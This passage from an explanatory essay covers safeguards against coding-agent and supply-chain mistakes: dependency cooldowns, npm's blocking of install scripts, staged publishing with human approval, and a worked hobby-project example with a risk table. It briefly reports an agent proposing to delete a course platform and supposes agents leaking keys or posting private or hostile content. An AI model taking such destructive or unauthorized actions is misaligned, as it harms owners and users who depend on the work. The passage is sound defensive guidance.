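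Nobody seems to have measured how many infections waiting has prevented in practice. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined which projects turned on Dependabot's delay, why, and how they set it, but not whether it kept infections out. Before the delay became the default, 135 of 1,462 popular projects (9%) had turned it on. Where the researchers could identify the reason, it was nearly always security. The most common general delay was seven days.

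If everyone waited before installing new releases, waiting would probably protect them somewhat less, but it would still offer some protection. In a forum discussion of *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, one participant asked whether anyone would be left to discover problems. The reply was that security companies claim to examine new releases without waiting for victims. The Cline case supports this, since StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the bad version after 14 minutes.

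Dependabot's delay applies only to the updates it proposes. If an agent installs packages directly, the installation program needs its own delay. According to a list by Willison (2026), the main installation programs for JavaScript and Python had all added one by February 2026. A delay also makes ordinary improvements arrive late. Urgent security fixes need an exception, which Dependabot makes automatically.

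npm has also limited what a new package can do on arrival. Since July 2026 its installation program has no longer run packages' setup scripts unless the user allows them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced. The unauthorized Cline release used such a script to install OpenClaw, so this default would have stopped it. It can't stop harmful code in the program itself, which runs when somebody opens it.

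### Human approval before release

Requiring approval just before release gives a person a last chance to notice a mistake before it reaches anyone else. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) introduced a version of this for packages. The pipeline uploads a release to a waiting area, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. An agent with a token can't give that approval unless it also has access to the phone.

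GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends letting pipelines upload releases for approval but not publish them. npm scans each release for malware before a maintainer can approve it. From around January 2027, tokens that skip a second proof of identity will no longer be able to publish directly.

Approval works only if the person understands what they are approving, and it doesn't make a mistake reversible. Alexey Grigorev saw his agent propose deleting his course platform and let it go ahead. There is no good measurement of how often approval prevents harm to outsiders, but it seems more likely to work if the owner gets two requests a month, each specifying what will become public, than fifty a day about commands. For messages, approval can mean that the agent writes drafts and a person sends them.

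### When other people rely on the result

The last assumption is that nobody else depends on the result, and an owner can't ensure this by changing settings on their computer. They can keep a project private or label it experimental, but people may rely on it anyway.

Owners can at least make themselves easy to reach, because outsiders often notice a problem first. Demir and colleagues sent 9,746 warning emails, but 58% bounced, and their automated messages reached only about two-thirds of the websites. A monitored address for security reports costs almost nothing and would have helped many of those websites' operators learn of the problem with their keys sooner.

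### A hobby project with one cloud key

Suppose the recipe program now lets users save their shopping lists online. An agent on the developer's laptop sends changes to the public repository, and each change triggers a release. A settings file holds one cloud key with full access to the database of saved lists, and the laptop also has a token for publishing the program.

The developer makes three changes:

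- **A test copy for the agent.** The agent gets a key to a second database filled with invented lists. The live key moves to the hosting service, where the agent can't read it.
- **Approval for releases.** The pipeline publishes without a stored token, and the developer approves each version. The developer revokes the old token and tells npm to refuse others.
- **A seven-day wait.** The installation program ignores newer versions of other people's packages.

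| How a mistake could reach other people | After the changes |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes users' lists | It can delete only invented ones |
| The agent's key gets into the public repository | A stranger who finds it can open only invented lists |
| The agent prepares a faulty version | The developer can stop it before release |
| A thief copies the laptop's publishing token | There is no token to copy |
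| An infected package runs on the laptop | Less likely, if someone discovers it within a week |
| The agent posts something private or hostile online | No change |

The changes close or narrow five of the six routes. Nobody knows how common each route is, so we can't tell how much of the risk the changes remove.

Creating the test copy might take an afternoon, and the developer will have to log in personally to repair live data. At two releases a month and three minutes each, approvals add 72 minutes a year. The wait makes no difference on most days but will occasionally delay a useful fix. A developer willing to make only two changes would do better to choose the test copy and the approvals, because they limit the agent's own mistakes as well as theft, while the wait protects only against other people's bad releases.

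The last route needs a GitHub login with narrower permissions, which can propose changes to this repository but can't create new repositories. The developer would also have to post the agent's comments by hand, which is tedious but means a person handles each comment before it reaches the people it is about.

The developer may still approve a version with a fault they missed. A backup that the live key can't delete would protect the saved lists, though not the files on users' own computers. Approving releases on a free morning also helps, because someone is then there to withdraw the version when the first complaint arrives.
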